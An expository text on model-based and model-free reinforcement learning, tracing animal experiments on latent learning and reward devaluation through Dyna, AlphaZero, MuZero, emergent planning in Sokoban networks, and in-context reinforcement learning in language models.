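In reinforcement learning, a *model* predicts the next state and reward for a given action. A *model-based* agent uses a model to work out where its actions would lead, while a *model-free* agent acts from learned habits or values alone. REINFORCE and TD learning are both model-free. When the world changes, a model-free agent has to experience the change, usually many times, before its behaviour adapts, but a model-based agent may only need to learn the new fact. Psychologists designed tests for this difference long before anyone wrote the algorithms.

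### Learning a maze without reward

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze with 14 choice points. One group found food at the end every day and another never did. The third found nothing for ten days, then food from the eleventh day on. If reward is what strengthens the correct turns, the third group should have started improving on day 11, at the pace the first group had shown in its first few days. *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* (Ormrod, 2008) recounts that its errors instead soon fell to the first group's level and then below it. Tolman called this *latent learning*, because the rats had been learning the maze all along but had no reason to hurry through it until there was food at the end.

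The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups without food still improved somewhat. Something else may have been rewarding them, perhaps being taken out of the maze at the end. A model-free rat could have learned small values in the right order, and the food might then have made it act on them more consistently.

Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt, at the University of Iowa, ran a test that avoids this problem. Their maze had two arms, with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. For seven days, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ran twice a day to each side, and every run ended with the same mild reward, a return to a cage with other rats. The experimenters then made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first trial, the hungry rats mostly went left and the thirsty rats mostly went right. Both arms had the same history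 of reward, so past reward could not have favoured either.

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe a similar result with salt. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for either plain water or a sodium solution. When the rats were later short of salt, those that had worked for the solution pressed more, although the lever no longer delivered anything.

Tolman thought that rats build a *cognitive map*, a representation of where things are that they can use to find new routes. In 1946 he and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered 18 other alleys. Few rats took the alleys next to the blocked one, which they would have favoured if they were acting from habit. According to Ormrod, by far the most common choice was an alley that led towards the food. The rats may have worked out this route without ever having tried it, or they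 may have been heading for a lamp that had shone near the food during training.

### Devaluing the reward

Mazes always leave some doubt of this kind, because an animal may be approaching a place it associates with food. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, at Cambridge, used a lever instead. Rats first learned to press it for sugar pellets. The experimenters then paired the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so the rats came to dislike them. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it delivered nothing, so no press ever led to a pellet the rat disliked. A model-free rat should therefore press as much as before, since it learned the value of pressing when it still liked the pellets.

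*Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) reviews the results. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less if they had an aversion to the pellets. In an experiment that Adams published in 1982, overtrained rats, which had earned 500 pellets, pressed about equally often with or without the aversion. When the lever delivered pellets again, the overtrained rats with the aversion pressed less, so they must have disliked the pellets during the earlier test too.

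The overtrained rat comes closer to pure selection, because its pressing changes only when pressing has a bad outcome. The rat with less training changes its pressing because of something that happened to the pellets away from the lever. Dolan and Dayan identify this *goal-directed* behaviour with model-based control, and habits with model-free control.

It is less clear what turns goal-directed action into habit. Adams gave some rats most of their 500 pellets free, with the lever out of reach, so that they made no more rewarded presses than the 100-pellet rats. The rats given free pellets also ignored the devaluation, which suggests that experience of the reward, and not only repetition of the action, contributes to habit. The reward schedule also matters. Rats formed habits faster when the lever delivered food after a certain time had passed than when it delivered food after a certain number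 of presses. Pressing faster earns more food only when the schedule depends on the number of presses.

Practice does not always produce a habit. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats on several responses and rewards, and the rats stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes rats that pressed for food only while a tone was on. They still pressed less for devalued pellets after 66 sessions.

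Habits are even harder to produce in people, at least in a laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In one, students learned to press a pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist, with either 6 or 99 training trials. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and counted how often the students kept pressing for that wrist. The longer training did not produce stronger habits, and two attempts to repeat the only earlier success also failed. There is therefore stronger evidence that animals evaluate outcomes before acting than that practice reliably stops them from doing so.

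### The two-step task

Devaluation gives one measurement per animal. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) used a task that tests for planning on every trial. Seventeen people each made about 200 pairs of choices. They first chose between two symbols. One symbol led to a red screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and the other did the reverse (the colours are illustrative). Each screen had its own two options for the second choice, and each option paid money with a probability that drifted slowly.

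The informative trials have a rare transition. Suppose both screens have an estimated value of 0.5. A person picks symbol A, which usually leads to red, but lands on blue and wins, so the estimate for blue rises to 0.6. Symbol A is now worth $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53$, and symbol B is worth $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.57$. A planner should therefore switch to B, while a learner that simply strengthens whatever came before a reward should stay with A.

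People used both model-free and model-based learning. A win made them more likely to repeat their choice overall, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, which simple reinforcement does not predict. Daw and colleagues fitted a model in which both kinds of value contribute to each choice. The median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based, with large differences between people.

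Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine, reflected model-based values as well as the model-free prediction error that researchers had expected it to follow. The model-based values had a stronger effect on this activity in people whose choices also reflected them more. Daw and colleagues took this as evidence against a separate model-free learner in the brain.

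The 39 per cent measures planning in this task, not how much people plan in general. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* shows through simulations that planning earns no more in this task than model-free learning, so people who planned made the effort for no extra reward. They might plan more in tasks where planning earns more.

### A maze in which the food moves

An example shows how many trials a planner can save. A rat starts in front of two doors, each opening into a room that leads to a box. After long training with food in the left box, the left door and left room have a value of 1, and the right door and right room have a value of 0. The experimenter then moves the food to the right box and puts the rat once in each box so that it can discover the change.

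If the rat has a model of the maze, it can work out that the right door leads to the right room and so to the food. It takes the right door on its next run without having tried the new route.

For a one-step Q-learner, the visits to the boxes change nothing, because the rat did not come through a door or a room whose value the visit could correct. Suppose it then runs left and right alternately, with a step size of 0.1 and no discounting. After $n$ runs to the left, the room's value is $0.9^n$. The door's value falls more slowly, because each run moves it towards the value the room had before that run:

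$$Q_{\text{left door}} = 0.9^n + 0.1\,n \times 0.9^{\,n-1}$$

The values on the right are 1 minus these. After 16 runs each way, the left door still has the higher value, 0.515 compared with 0.485, but the right door's value becomes higher on the next run.

| Learner | Real runs before it prefers the right door | With one more room on each side |
|---|---|---|
| One-step Q-learning | 33 | 53 |
| Monte Carlo | 14 | 14 |
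| Planning with a model | 0 | 0 |

Forcing the learner to alternate between the doors helps it. If it always took the door with the higher value, it would go left forever, because the left door's value would shrink towards zero without reaching it and the right door's value would stay at exactly zero.

### Dyna and simulated experience

A learner can also keep the Q-learning rule and supply it with imagined runs. Richard Sutton proposed this in 1990 under the name *Dyna*. The basic version works as follows:

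1. The agent takes a real step and updates its action values by Q-learning.
2. It records in its model which reward and which next state followed that action.
3. It picks a state and an action at random from the record, looks up what followed, and applies the Q-learning update as though this had just happened.
4. It repeats the third step a fixed number of times before it takes another real step.

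In the maze with the moved food, a Dyna agent whose model includes the new contents of the boxes could make all 33 runs in simulation before it moved. Sutton and Barto's textbook gives results for a larger grid maze. Without simulated steps, the agent needed about 25 episodes to find a near-optimal route. With five simulated steps after each real one, it needed about five episodes, and with 50, about three.

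Dyna uses the same update rule as Q-learning but also applies it to outcomes simulated by a model. An action's value can therefore rise or fall many times for each time the agent takes that action. In the basic version, every simulated step copies one the agent has experienced, although the agent may combine these steps into routes it has never followed.

### Tree search in AlphaZero

Dyna uses its model to improve stored values. A planner can also use a model when choosing an action, to examine its current position. The best-known programs of this kind come from DeepMind. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended it to chess and shogi as AlphaZero.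 Both programs have a perfect model because they contain the rules of the game.

A neural network looks at a position $s$ and produces a probability $P(s,a)$ for each move, along with a value $v$, its forecast of the result. (In AlphaZero a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.) The program then runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, a series of simulated lines of play that start from the current position. At each point in a simulation it follows the move with the highest total of

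$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of earlier simulations that took move $a$ from that position, $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions those simulations reached, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network considers likely and that the search has not examined much. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position. The program then adds it to the tree and includes its value in the averages for all the moves that led there. These programs do not play the simulated games out to the end, despite the method's name.

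Suppose the network gives move $a$ a probability of 0.85 and move $b$ 0.15, but every position after $a$ has a value of 0 for the player and every position after $b$ has a value of 0.5. With $c = 1$, the first five simulations all follow $a$. The sixth follows $b$ and returns a value of 0.5, so most later ones also follow $b$. After 20 simulations, the search has visited $a$ 6 times and $b$ 14 times. If the program chooses in proportion to these visits, it plays $b$ with a probability of 0.7.

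### A move can gain without winning

The search also provides the training target for the network. After a game with result $z$, the program adjusts its parameters to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a)\,\log P(s,a)$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The value is trained towards the real result. The move probabilities are trained towards $\pi_{\text{search}}$, the shares of visits in the search. For a softmax policy, the update pushes each move's score in proportion to $\pi_{\text{search}}(a) - P(s,a)$, so in the example it pushes the score of $b$ up by 0.55 and the score of $a$ down by 0.55.

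The result $z$ does not appear in that update. $b$ gains the same amount when the program plays $a$, as it does in 30 per cent of such games, and when it plays $b$ and loses. REINFORCE, by contrast, would credit $b$ only after the program played it, and in proportion to the return.

This breaks the requirements that only tried variants gain and that they gain by real outcomes. But real outcomes do correct the process, through the value. If games that reach the positions after $b$ keep ending in defeat, the network's values for those positions fall, later searches visit $b$ less, and the policy follows. (Whether the search is itself a kind of selection, among simulated lines of play, is a separate question.)

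AlphaGo Zero did include one clear case of selection. Each newly trained player had to win 55 per cent of its games against the best earlier player before it could generate training games. AlphaZero dropped this contest and continually updated a single network. It still won by 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

### Playing strength with and without search

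Silver and colleagues also measured how well AlphaGo Zero's network plays Go without search, by having it play the move it gave the highest probability. They reported ratings on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75 per cent chance of winning.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
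| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Search adds 2,130 Elo points. If the Elo scale held over so large a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet the network alone plays almost as well as AlphaGo Fan, which used search. Training has turned much of what earlier searches found into something like a habit, which the network can use without looking ahead.

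AlphaZero's chess results show how much the learned evaluation contributes. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading chess program, examined 70 million. Over 100 games, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish therefore could not keep up by searching through an exact model, even with nearly 900 times as many positions.

### MuZero's learned model

In most tasks, the agent is not given the rules. *MuZero*, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, learns a model and searches with it. One network turns the agent's observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for positions. The search then runs as before,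 except that it simulates each move with the learned model instead of the rules.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a record on a standard benchmark of 57 Atari games. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Jessica Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero's planning helped most during training, where it supplies better targets for the policy and better data, and that shallow searches were often enough.

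MuZero trains its model to predict only rewards, values and the search's move probabilities, not to reconstruct the screen or the board, so the hidden states need not resemble anything in the world. This design was a deliberate response to a problem with learned models.

### Accurate models and useful models

Training a model to make its predictions as accurate as possible counts every detail equally, even though only some details affect which action is best. In the maze with two doors, suppose a model is right about 99 facts in 100, including the colour of every wall and the smell of every room, but has the food in the wrong box. It would lead the rat to an empty box, while a model that was wrong about everything except the box would lead it to the food.

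Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They found that a model's accuracy in predicting the next step did not always correlate with the performance of an agent that planned with it. Improving the model's predictions can therefore leave the agent's behaviour unchanged or make it worse.

Because MuZero's model predicts only what matters for the present policy, it may be wrong about the different policies a planner needs to compare. Jinke He and colleagues found in *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2023) that MuZero's models were poor at evaluating unfamiliar policies, which limits how far planning can improve on the current policy.

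### Planners that exploit their models

A planner searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to find plans that the model overrates. A policy trained to follow its critic's gradient has the same bias, but a long plan gives the model more chances to be wrong. If a model has a 99 per cent chance of being right about each step, it is right about all of a 50-step plan only 61 per cent of the time. A search through thousands of such plans will favour those where the model's errors make the predicted outcome better.

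In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a model of a video game on recordings of random play, then trained a small controller entirely inside the model. In the game, monsters throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives. A setting called temperature controlled how random the model's predictions were.

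| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.0 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| (random play) | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the model's monsters often threw no fireballs, so the controller learned nothing useful about avoiding them and did slightly worse than random play in the real game. A higher temperature made the model more random and harder to exploit, and the controller trained in it scored lower there but survived longer in the real game.

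The controllers came from an evolutionary algorithm, which is about as close to natural selection as machine learning gets. Bad controllers could still score well because their scores came from a forecast, and it takes a real outcome to expose a bad controller, whatever method trained it.

A model's errors can last longer when they make the world look worse than it is. If a model wrongly predicts food behind a door, the agent goes there and discovers the error, but if it wrongly includes a wall, the agent never goes to look. Sutton and Barto describe a maze in which a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps. A Dyna agent that had already learned the long way round never found the shortcut, because it was missing from every simulated run. Their remedy adds a bonus to the simulated reward of any action that the agent has not tried for a long time. Planning then leads the agent to try those actions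 again, and it corrects the model by trial and error.

### Networks that learn to plan on their own

All these programs plan because engineers gave them a planning algorithm. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind reported that a network without one behaved as though it planned. It played *Sokoban*, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets on a small grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless move may make the puzzle unsolvable. The training was model-free, yet the network solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

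Such behaviour could also come from a large stock of clever habits. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a network of this type. It had three layers that exchanged information three times per move, and it had trained on 250 million moves. For every square of the 8-by-8 grid, they tested whether they could predict from the network's activity the direction from which the player would next step onto that square, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activity. These probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the puzzle, so they were reading information present in the network rather than solving the puzzle themselves.

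Together, the answers for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive rounds of computation, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several growing in parallel. Some routes changed course after running into an obstacle, and sometimes a box's route switched to another target. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five moves, the predicted routes came to match the player's later behaviour more closely.

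To test whether the routes guided behaviour, the researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one. They then added activity to the network that marked the short route as unused and the start of the long route as the path to take. An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

| Layer changed | Player takes the long route (%) | Same, with random changes (%) | Box takes the long route (%) | Same, with random changes (%) |
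|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 34 | 56 | 32 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 73 | 31 |
| 3 | 99 | 28 | 81 | 4 |

The random changes were of similar size, and although their success rates varied widely between attempts, the gap is still large in most cases. During training, the internal routes appeared at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra thinking time. Together, these results make a collection of habits an unlikely explanation. The evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans is weaker, because it rests mostly on examples in which a route changed for the better.

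Training changed the network's weights in the ordinary way, according to the rewards of moves it had actually made. Nobody rewarded it for planning itself. Planning spread because networks that did more of it solved more puzzles, much as natural selection could favour animals that look ahead. But once trained, the network could reject a route it had never taken because that route was going to fail.

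Sokoban may be an especially favourable case. The network's layers have the same 8-by-8 layout as the puzzle, which makes a map easy to store, and what happens on a square depends only on its neighbours. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a differently designed network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

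*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) supports a related but narrower claim about transformers, the networks behind language models. It describes a transformer with $k$ layers that searches a graph, or set of linked points, and can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, which is 5 steps with five layers and 33 with eight. The paper also proves that gradient training can find this solution. However, the training data were carefully chosen examples of step-by-step reasoning, so the transformer had searches to imitate, unlike the Sokoban network, which learned only from rewards.

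## In-context learning without weight changes

Most of the learning described so far changes something the system stores, such as a policy's scores, a critic's values or the entries in a model. A trained neural network can also learn a new task while its weights stay fixed, which is called *in-context learning*. Language models do this whenever they pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt. What the network learns exists only in its activity and disappears when the task ends. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, the network improves by acting and receiving rewards.

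### Training a network to learn

Two groups described the basic method in the same month: Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. The usual name for it is *meta-reinforcement learning*. Both groups used a *recurrent network*, which carries part of its activity (the hidden state) from each step to the next. Training works as follows:

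1. The training program picks a task at random from a large family and clears the hidden state.
2. The network acts. At every step it receives its own last action and the reward that followed, along with any new observation.
3. The hidden state carries over for as long as the network works on that task, even if the task consists of several episodes.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the whole task.
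5. The program moves on to a new task. After many thousands of tasks, it freezes the weights.

The weight changes are the *outer loop*. The *inner loop* is whatever the network does within a task to find out which actions are rewarded. The outer loop doesn't specify how the network should learn within a task, but the right actions differ from task to task, so a network that ignored its history could only guess. In one of Duan and colleagues' tests, a maze with a hidden target, the best strategy is to search the maze in the first episode and go straight to the target in the next.

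Many of the tests were *bandit* problems, named after slot machines, in which the network chooses repeatedly among several arms that each give a reward with an unknown probability. Wang and colleagues trained a network with 48 recurrent units on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, then tested it with frozen weights on 300 new ones. It lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but more than the Gittins index, the theoretically best method. A network that did not receive the reward as an input performed at chance. These results overstate the method's performance somewhat, because they average the best five of 100 training settings.

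Duan and colleagues used more arms. The table gives the average total reward when each pull pays 1 or nothing.

| Bandit | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did worse than the Gittins method on the largest problem. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, it performed as well as that method. This kind of network could therefore carry out a better learning rule than the one the outer loop had found.

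### A two-armed bandit pull by pull

A two-armed bandit shows how a network can learn without any change to its weights. Suppose one arm gives a reward 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, but the network isn't given the information about which is which. It can solve this with a single number in its hidden state, $h$, which starts at 0 for each new bandit. This number rises by 1 after a reward from the left arm or no reward from the right, and falls by 1 after no reward from the left arm or a reward from the right. The network pulls the left arm if $h$ is positive, the right arm if $h$ is negative, and either one if $h$ is zero.

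These rules never change, so fixed weights can encode them. Each step of $h$ multiplies or divides by 3 the odds that the left arm is better, because $0.75/0.25 = 3$. In the run below, the right arm is better, but the left arm happens to give a reward on the first pull.

| Pull | Arm | Reward | $h$ afterwards | Probability that left is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1 | +1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Left | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
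| 3 | Left | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Right | 1 | −2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Right | 1 | −3 | 0.04 |

After three pulls the network switches to the right arm, which it has never tried. By contrast, REINFORCE with no baseline, a step size of 0.1 and equal starting scores would not change its scores after the two failures. After the same five pulls, it would choose the right arm only 53 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues trained networks on linked arms like these, where pulling either arm gives information about both. The networks learned to use the link and did better on linked arms than networks trained on unrelated arms.

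### An inner loop with its own rules

The inner loop can differ from the outer loop in more than speed. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that the brain contains both loops. In their theory, dopamine slowly adjusts the connections of the prefrontal cortex, and activity there then does the fast learning. They simulated a bandit whose payoffs were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile. With its weights frozen, the network adapted faster in the volatile periods, as people do. Its effective learning rate was thousands of times the outer loop's rate of 0.00005.

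The network also behaved like a planner on the two-step task, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. Wang and colleagues had warned in the 2016 paper that this behavior does not prove that a network looks ahead. A model-free learner can behave the same way if it has a suitable description of its situation, and they suspected that their network worked this way.

Animals also learn in ways that fit the theory. Harry Harlow gave monkeys pairs of unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After long practice, the monkeys needed only one trial to learn which object in a new pair hid the food. If the first object they tried had none, they chose the other from then on. The simulated network learned to do the same with pairs of images, although only 14 of 50 training runs reached top performance.

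In these cases behaviour changes with its consequences, although reward updates no weights. This is selection by consequences in Skinner's broad sense, but when the monkey's first object brings no reward, the monkey becomes more likely to choose the second before it has tried that object. The inner loop therefore breaks the requirements that only variants already tried become more likely, and that they do so because of their own outcomes. This holds whatever rule the outer loop follows, and even a purely selective outer loop could produce a network that learns by inference if such networks earned more reward.

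The nearest biological comparison is a genome that builds a learning brain. Natural selection changes genomes according to how many descendants their carriers leave. The brain then learns by its own rules, and nothing it learns enters the genes, much as the network's hidden state does not carry over to the next task. How well each learns also depends on the conditions that shaped it. Wang and colleagues found that training on bandits with linked arms hurt performance on bandits with unrelated arms, and an animal may likewise learn badly in an environment its ancestors never encountered.

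The comparison is looser for the outer loop, because Wang and colleagues trained their networks with an actor-critic method and natural selection has no critic.

### Algorithm Distillation and the first signs in language models

An outer loop can produce in-context reinforcement learning without optimizing for reward. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many tasks and recorded every action and reward throughout training. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from the history before it. Because behaviour improves over each history, the transformer must continue the improvement to predict accurately. On a new task, its context fills with its own actions and rewards, and it continues that history in the same way.

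In one test, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9-by-9 room. The training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of positions, but the transformer came close to the best possible score on combinations that were mostly new to it. On similar tasks, a transformer trained only on expert behaviour mostly failed to learn, because its training data contained no examples of an agent improving. The transformer needed a context long enough to hold two to four whole episodes to learn nearly as well as possible.

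The transformer was trained to imitate failures as closely as successes, so reward did not select among its behaviours. Reward had shaped the algorithms that produced the training histories, and the transformer learned to respond to reward by imitating those histories.

Language models, which train mainly by predicting text, may acquire something similar by accident. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence of this in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They found that Meta's Llama 3 70B could solve three simple reinforcement learning tasks from its prompt. Using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler components, they found components that closely matched temporal-difference errors. Interventions confirmed that these components contributed to the model's estimates of action values.

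### Whether language models use the reward

Researchers have since disagreed about how much language models learn from rewards in a prompt. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer, receive a number labelled as a reward, and then try again with all its earlier answers and rewards in the prompt. Instructions told the model to try something new or to improve on its best attempts.

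Song and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 100 problems in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Other tests covered creative writing, olympiad mathematics and ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. Answers improved as the context grew, and the method beat Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which a model writes criticisms of its own attempts. Performance dropped when they left out the rewards. They conclude that the model is doing reinforcement learning because it behaves as a reinforcement learner would.

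Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by giving models false rewards. On two sets of programming problems and on ScienceWorld, the small model Qwen-3.5-9B did better when its prompt included its earlier attempts. But the improvement was nearly the same when the researchers reversed the rewards, replaced them with random numbers or removed them. In the two-armed bandit above, reversing the rewards would reverse the sign of $h$ and send the network to the worse arm.

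Kwon and colleagues then tested six models on 60 programming problems each, with the same five earlier attempts in every prompt. Of the 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement with true rewards. Another 133 improved, but did at least as well with reversed or random rewards. Only 14 did best with true rewards.

The figure of 14 is weaker evidence than it seems. If the models had ignored the rewards, the true rewards should still have given the best result by chance in roughly a third of the 147 combinations that improved. The much lower count suggests that ties were common, perhaps because a model often solved the problem fully in every condition, which makes that problem useless for testing whether rewards matter.

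In a separate measurement, with ten earlier programs in the prompt, the share of new programs that duplicated one of them rose from 16 to 34 per cent, even with no rewards shown. Seeing the worst of the ten raised its log-probability by 0.416 per token, or by 0.360 when its true, low reward was also shown. The reward therefore pushed in the right direction, but Kwon and colleagues estimate that its effect was only about 14 per cent as large as that of showing the program at all. Copying earlier behaviour whether it succeeded or failed is closer to inheritance without selection than to reinforcement.

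Both results may be right for the models they cover. Kwon and colleagues used small and mid-sized models, and instructions to explore or exploit had little effect on them. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may make more use of rewards.

Exploration is another weakness. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which language models played bandits and simple games. The models settled too early on whatever had been rewarded so far, favoured actions that appeared often in the prompt, and failed to act on things they knew. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the meanings of the options' names also bias which ones a model tries.

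One remedy is to use the outer loop of 2016 again. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains language models for their total reward over several episodes, so a failed experiment in an early episode can lead to more reward later. *MAGE* (2026) trains a model on series of episodes against the same opponent and rewards it for the last one. Between episodes, the model writes itself notes about what it has found.

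### Bayesian updating as a replicator equation

A defender of the selection view can reply that selection continues in the inner loop, but among hypotheses instead of actions. *Bayesian updating* revises the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the evidence. In meta-reinforcement learning, the family of training tasks determines the initial probability of each kind of task. The policy with the highest average reward updates these probabilities correctly and acts on them optimally. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a network trained fully to its optimum would mimic this policy with its weights fixed. Real networks only approximate it, as the result with 50 arms shows.

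Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, independently pointed out that Bayesian updating has the form of a replicator equation in discrete time. The two rules are

$$q_i' = q_i\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f} \qquad\qquad P(H_i|E) = P(H_i)\,\frac{P(E|H_i)}{P(E)}$$

On the left, $q_i$ is a type's share, $f_i$ is its fitness and $\bar f$ is the mean fitness, as before, and $q_i'$ is the type's share one generation later. On the right, $P(H_i)$ is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence $E$, and $P(H_i|E)$ is its probability afterwards. The *likelihood* $P(E|H_i)$ is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and $P(E)$ is the average likelihood over all the hypotheses.

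The third and fourth pulls of the bandit are an example. One hypothesis is that the left arm is better, and the other is that the right arm is better.

| | Left is better | Right is better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before pull 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Likelihood of a failure on the left | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Probability after pull 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| Likelihood of a reward on the right | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
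| Probability after pull 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | |

A biologist would get the same numbers for two types of organism that start with equal shares of a population and leave an average of 0.25 and 0.75 offspring per generation. After two generations, the population would be smaller, but the shares would be 0.1 and 0.9.

Shalizi compares Bayesian updating to natural selection without variation in a changing environment. No new hypotheses appear, and the existing ones change only in probability, so the fourth condition of pure selection holds exactly. Harper notes that the replicator equation is more general than Bayesian updating, since an organism's fitness can depend on how common the other types are. A hypothesis's likelihood does not depend on the probabilities of the other hypotheses. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) cites a proof that the replicator equation with mutation is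 not a Bayesian update, and stresses that many processes share the replicator form without being inference.

### What the identity leaves out

The equations match because likelihood takes the place of fitness, but a hypothesis gains probability by predicting what happened, whether or not that was good for the agent. Suppose the agent also considers a third hypothesis, that each arm produces a reward only 10 per cent of the time. This hypothesis gives every failure a likelihood of 0.9, so it gains probability whenever the agent gets no reward.

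A hypothesis also doesn't have to guide an action to gain probability. The odds that the right arm was better tripled at the third pull, while the agent was still pulling the left arm. The update would have been the same if the agent had watched someone else play.

Thompson sampling restores part of the link to behaviour. It picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. With the linked arms, the chance of pulling the left arm always equals the probability that left is better, so the agent's action probabilities also follow the replicator equation. In the example, the left arm's share is 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.1. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) draws the same connection for a broader class of agents.

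That link fails when an agent acts purely to gain information. Wang and colleagues trained a network on a bandit with 11 arms and only five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount revealed which arm gave 5. Thompson sampling never pulls the eleventh arm, because no hypothesis makes it the best choice. An agent that tries the other arms one by one, and stays with the best arm once it finds it, can expect a total of 11. Pulling the eleventh arm first gives an expected $0.55 + 4 \times 5 = 20.55$, and the trained network learned to do this. The eleventh arm has the lowest average reward, but the outer loop favoured networks that pulled it because it counted the reward from all five pulls.

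## Planning and learning redescribed as selection

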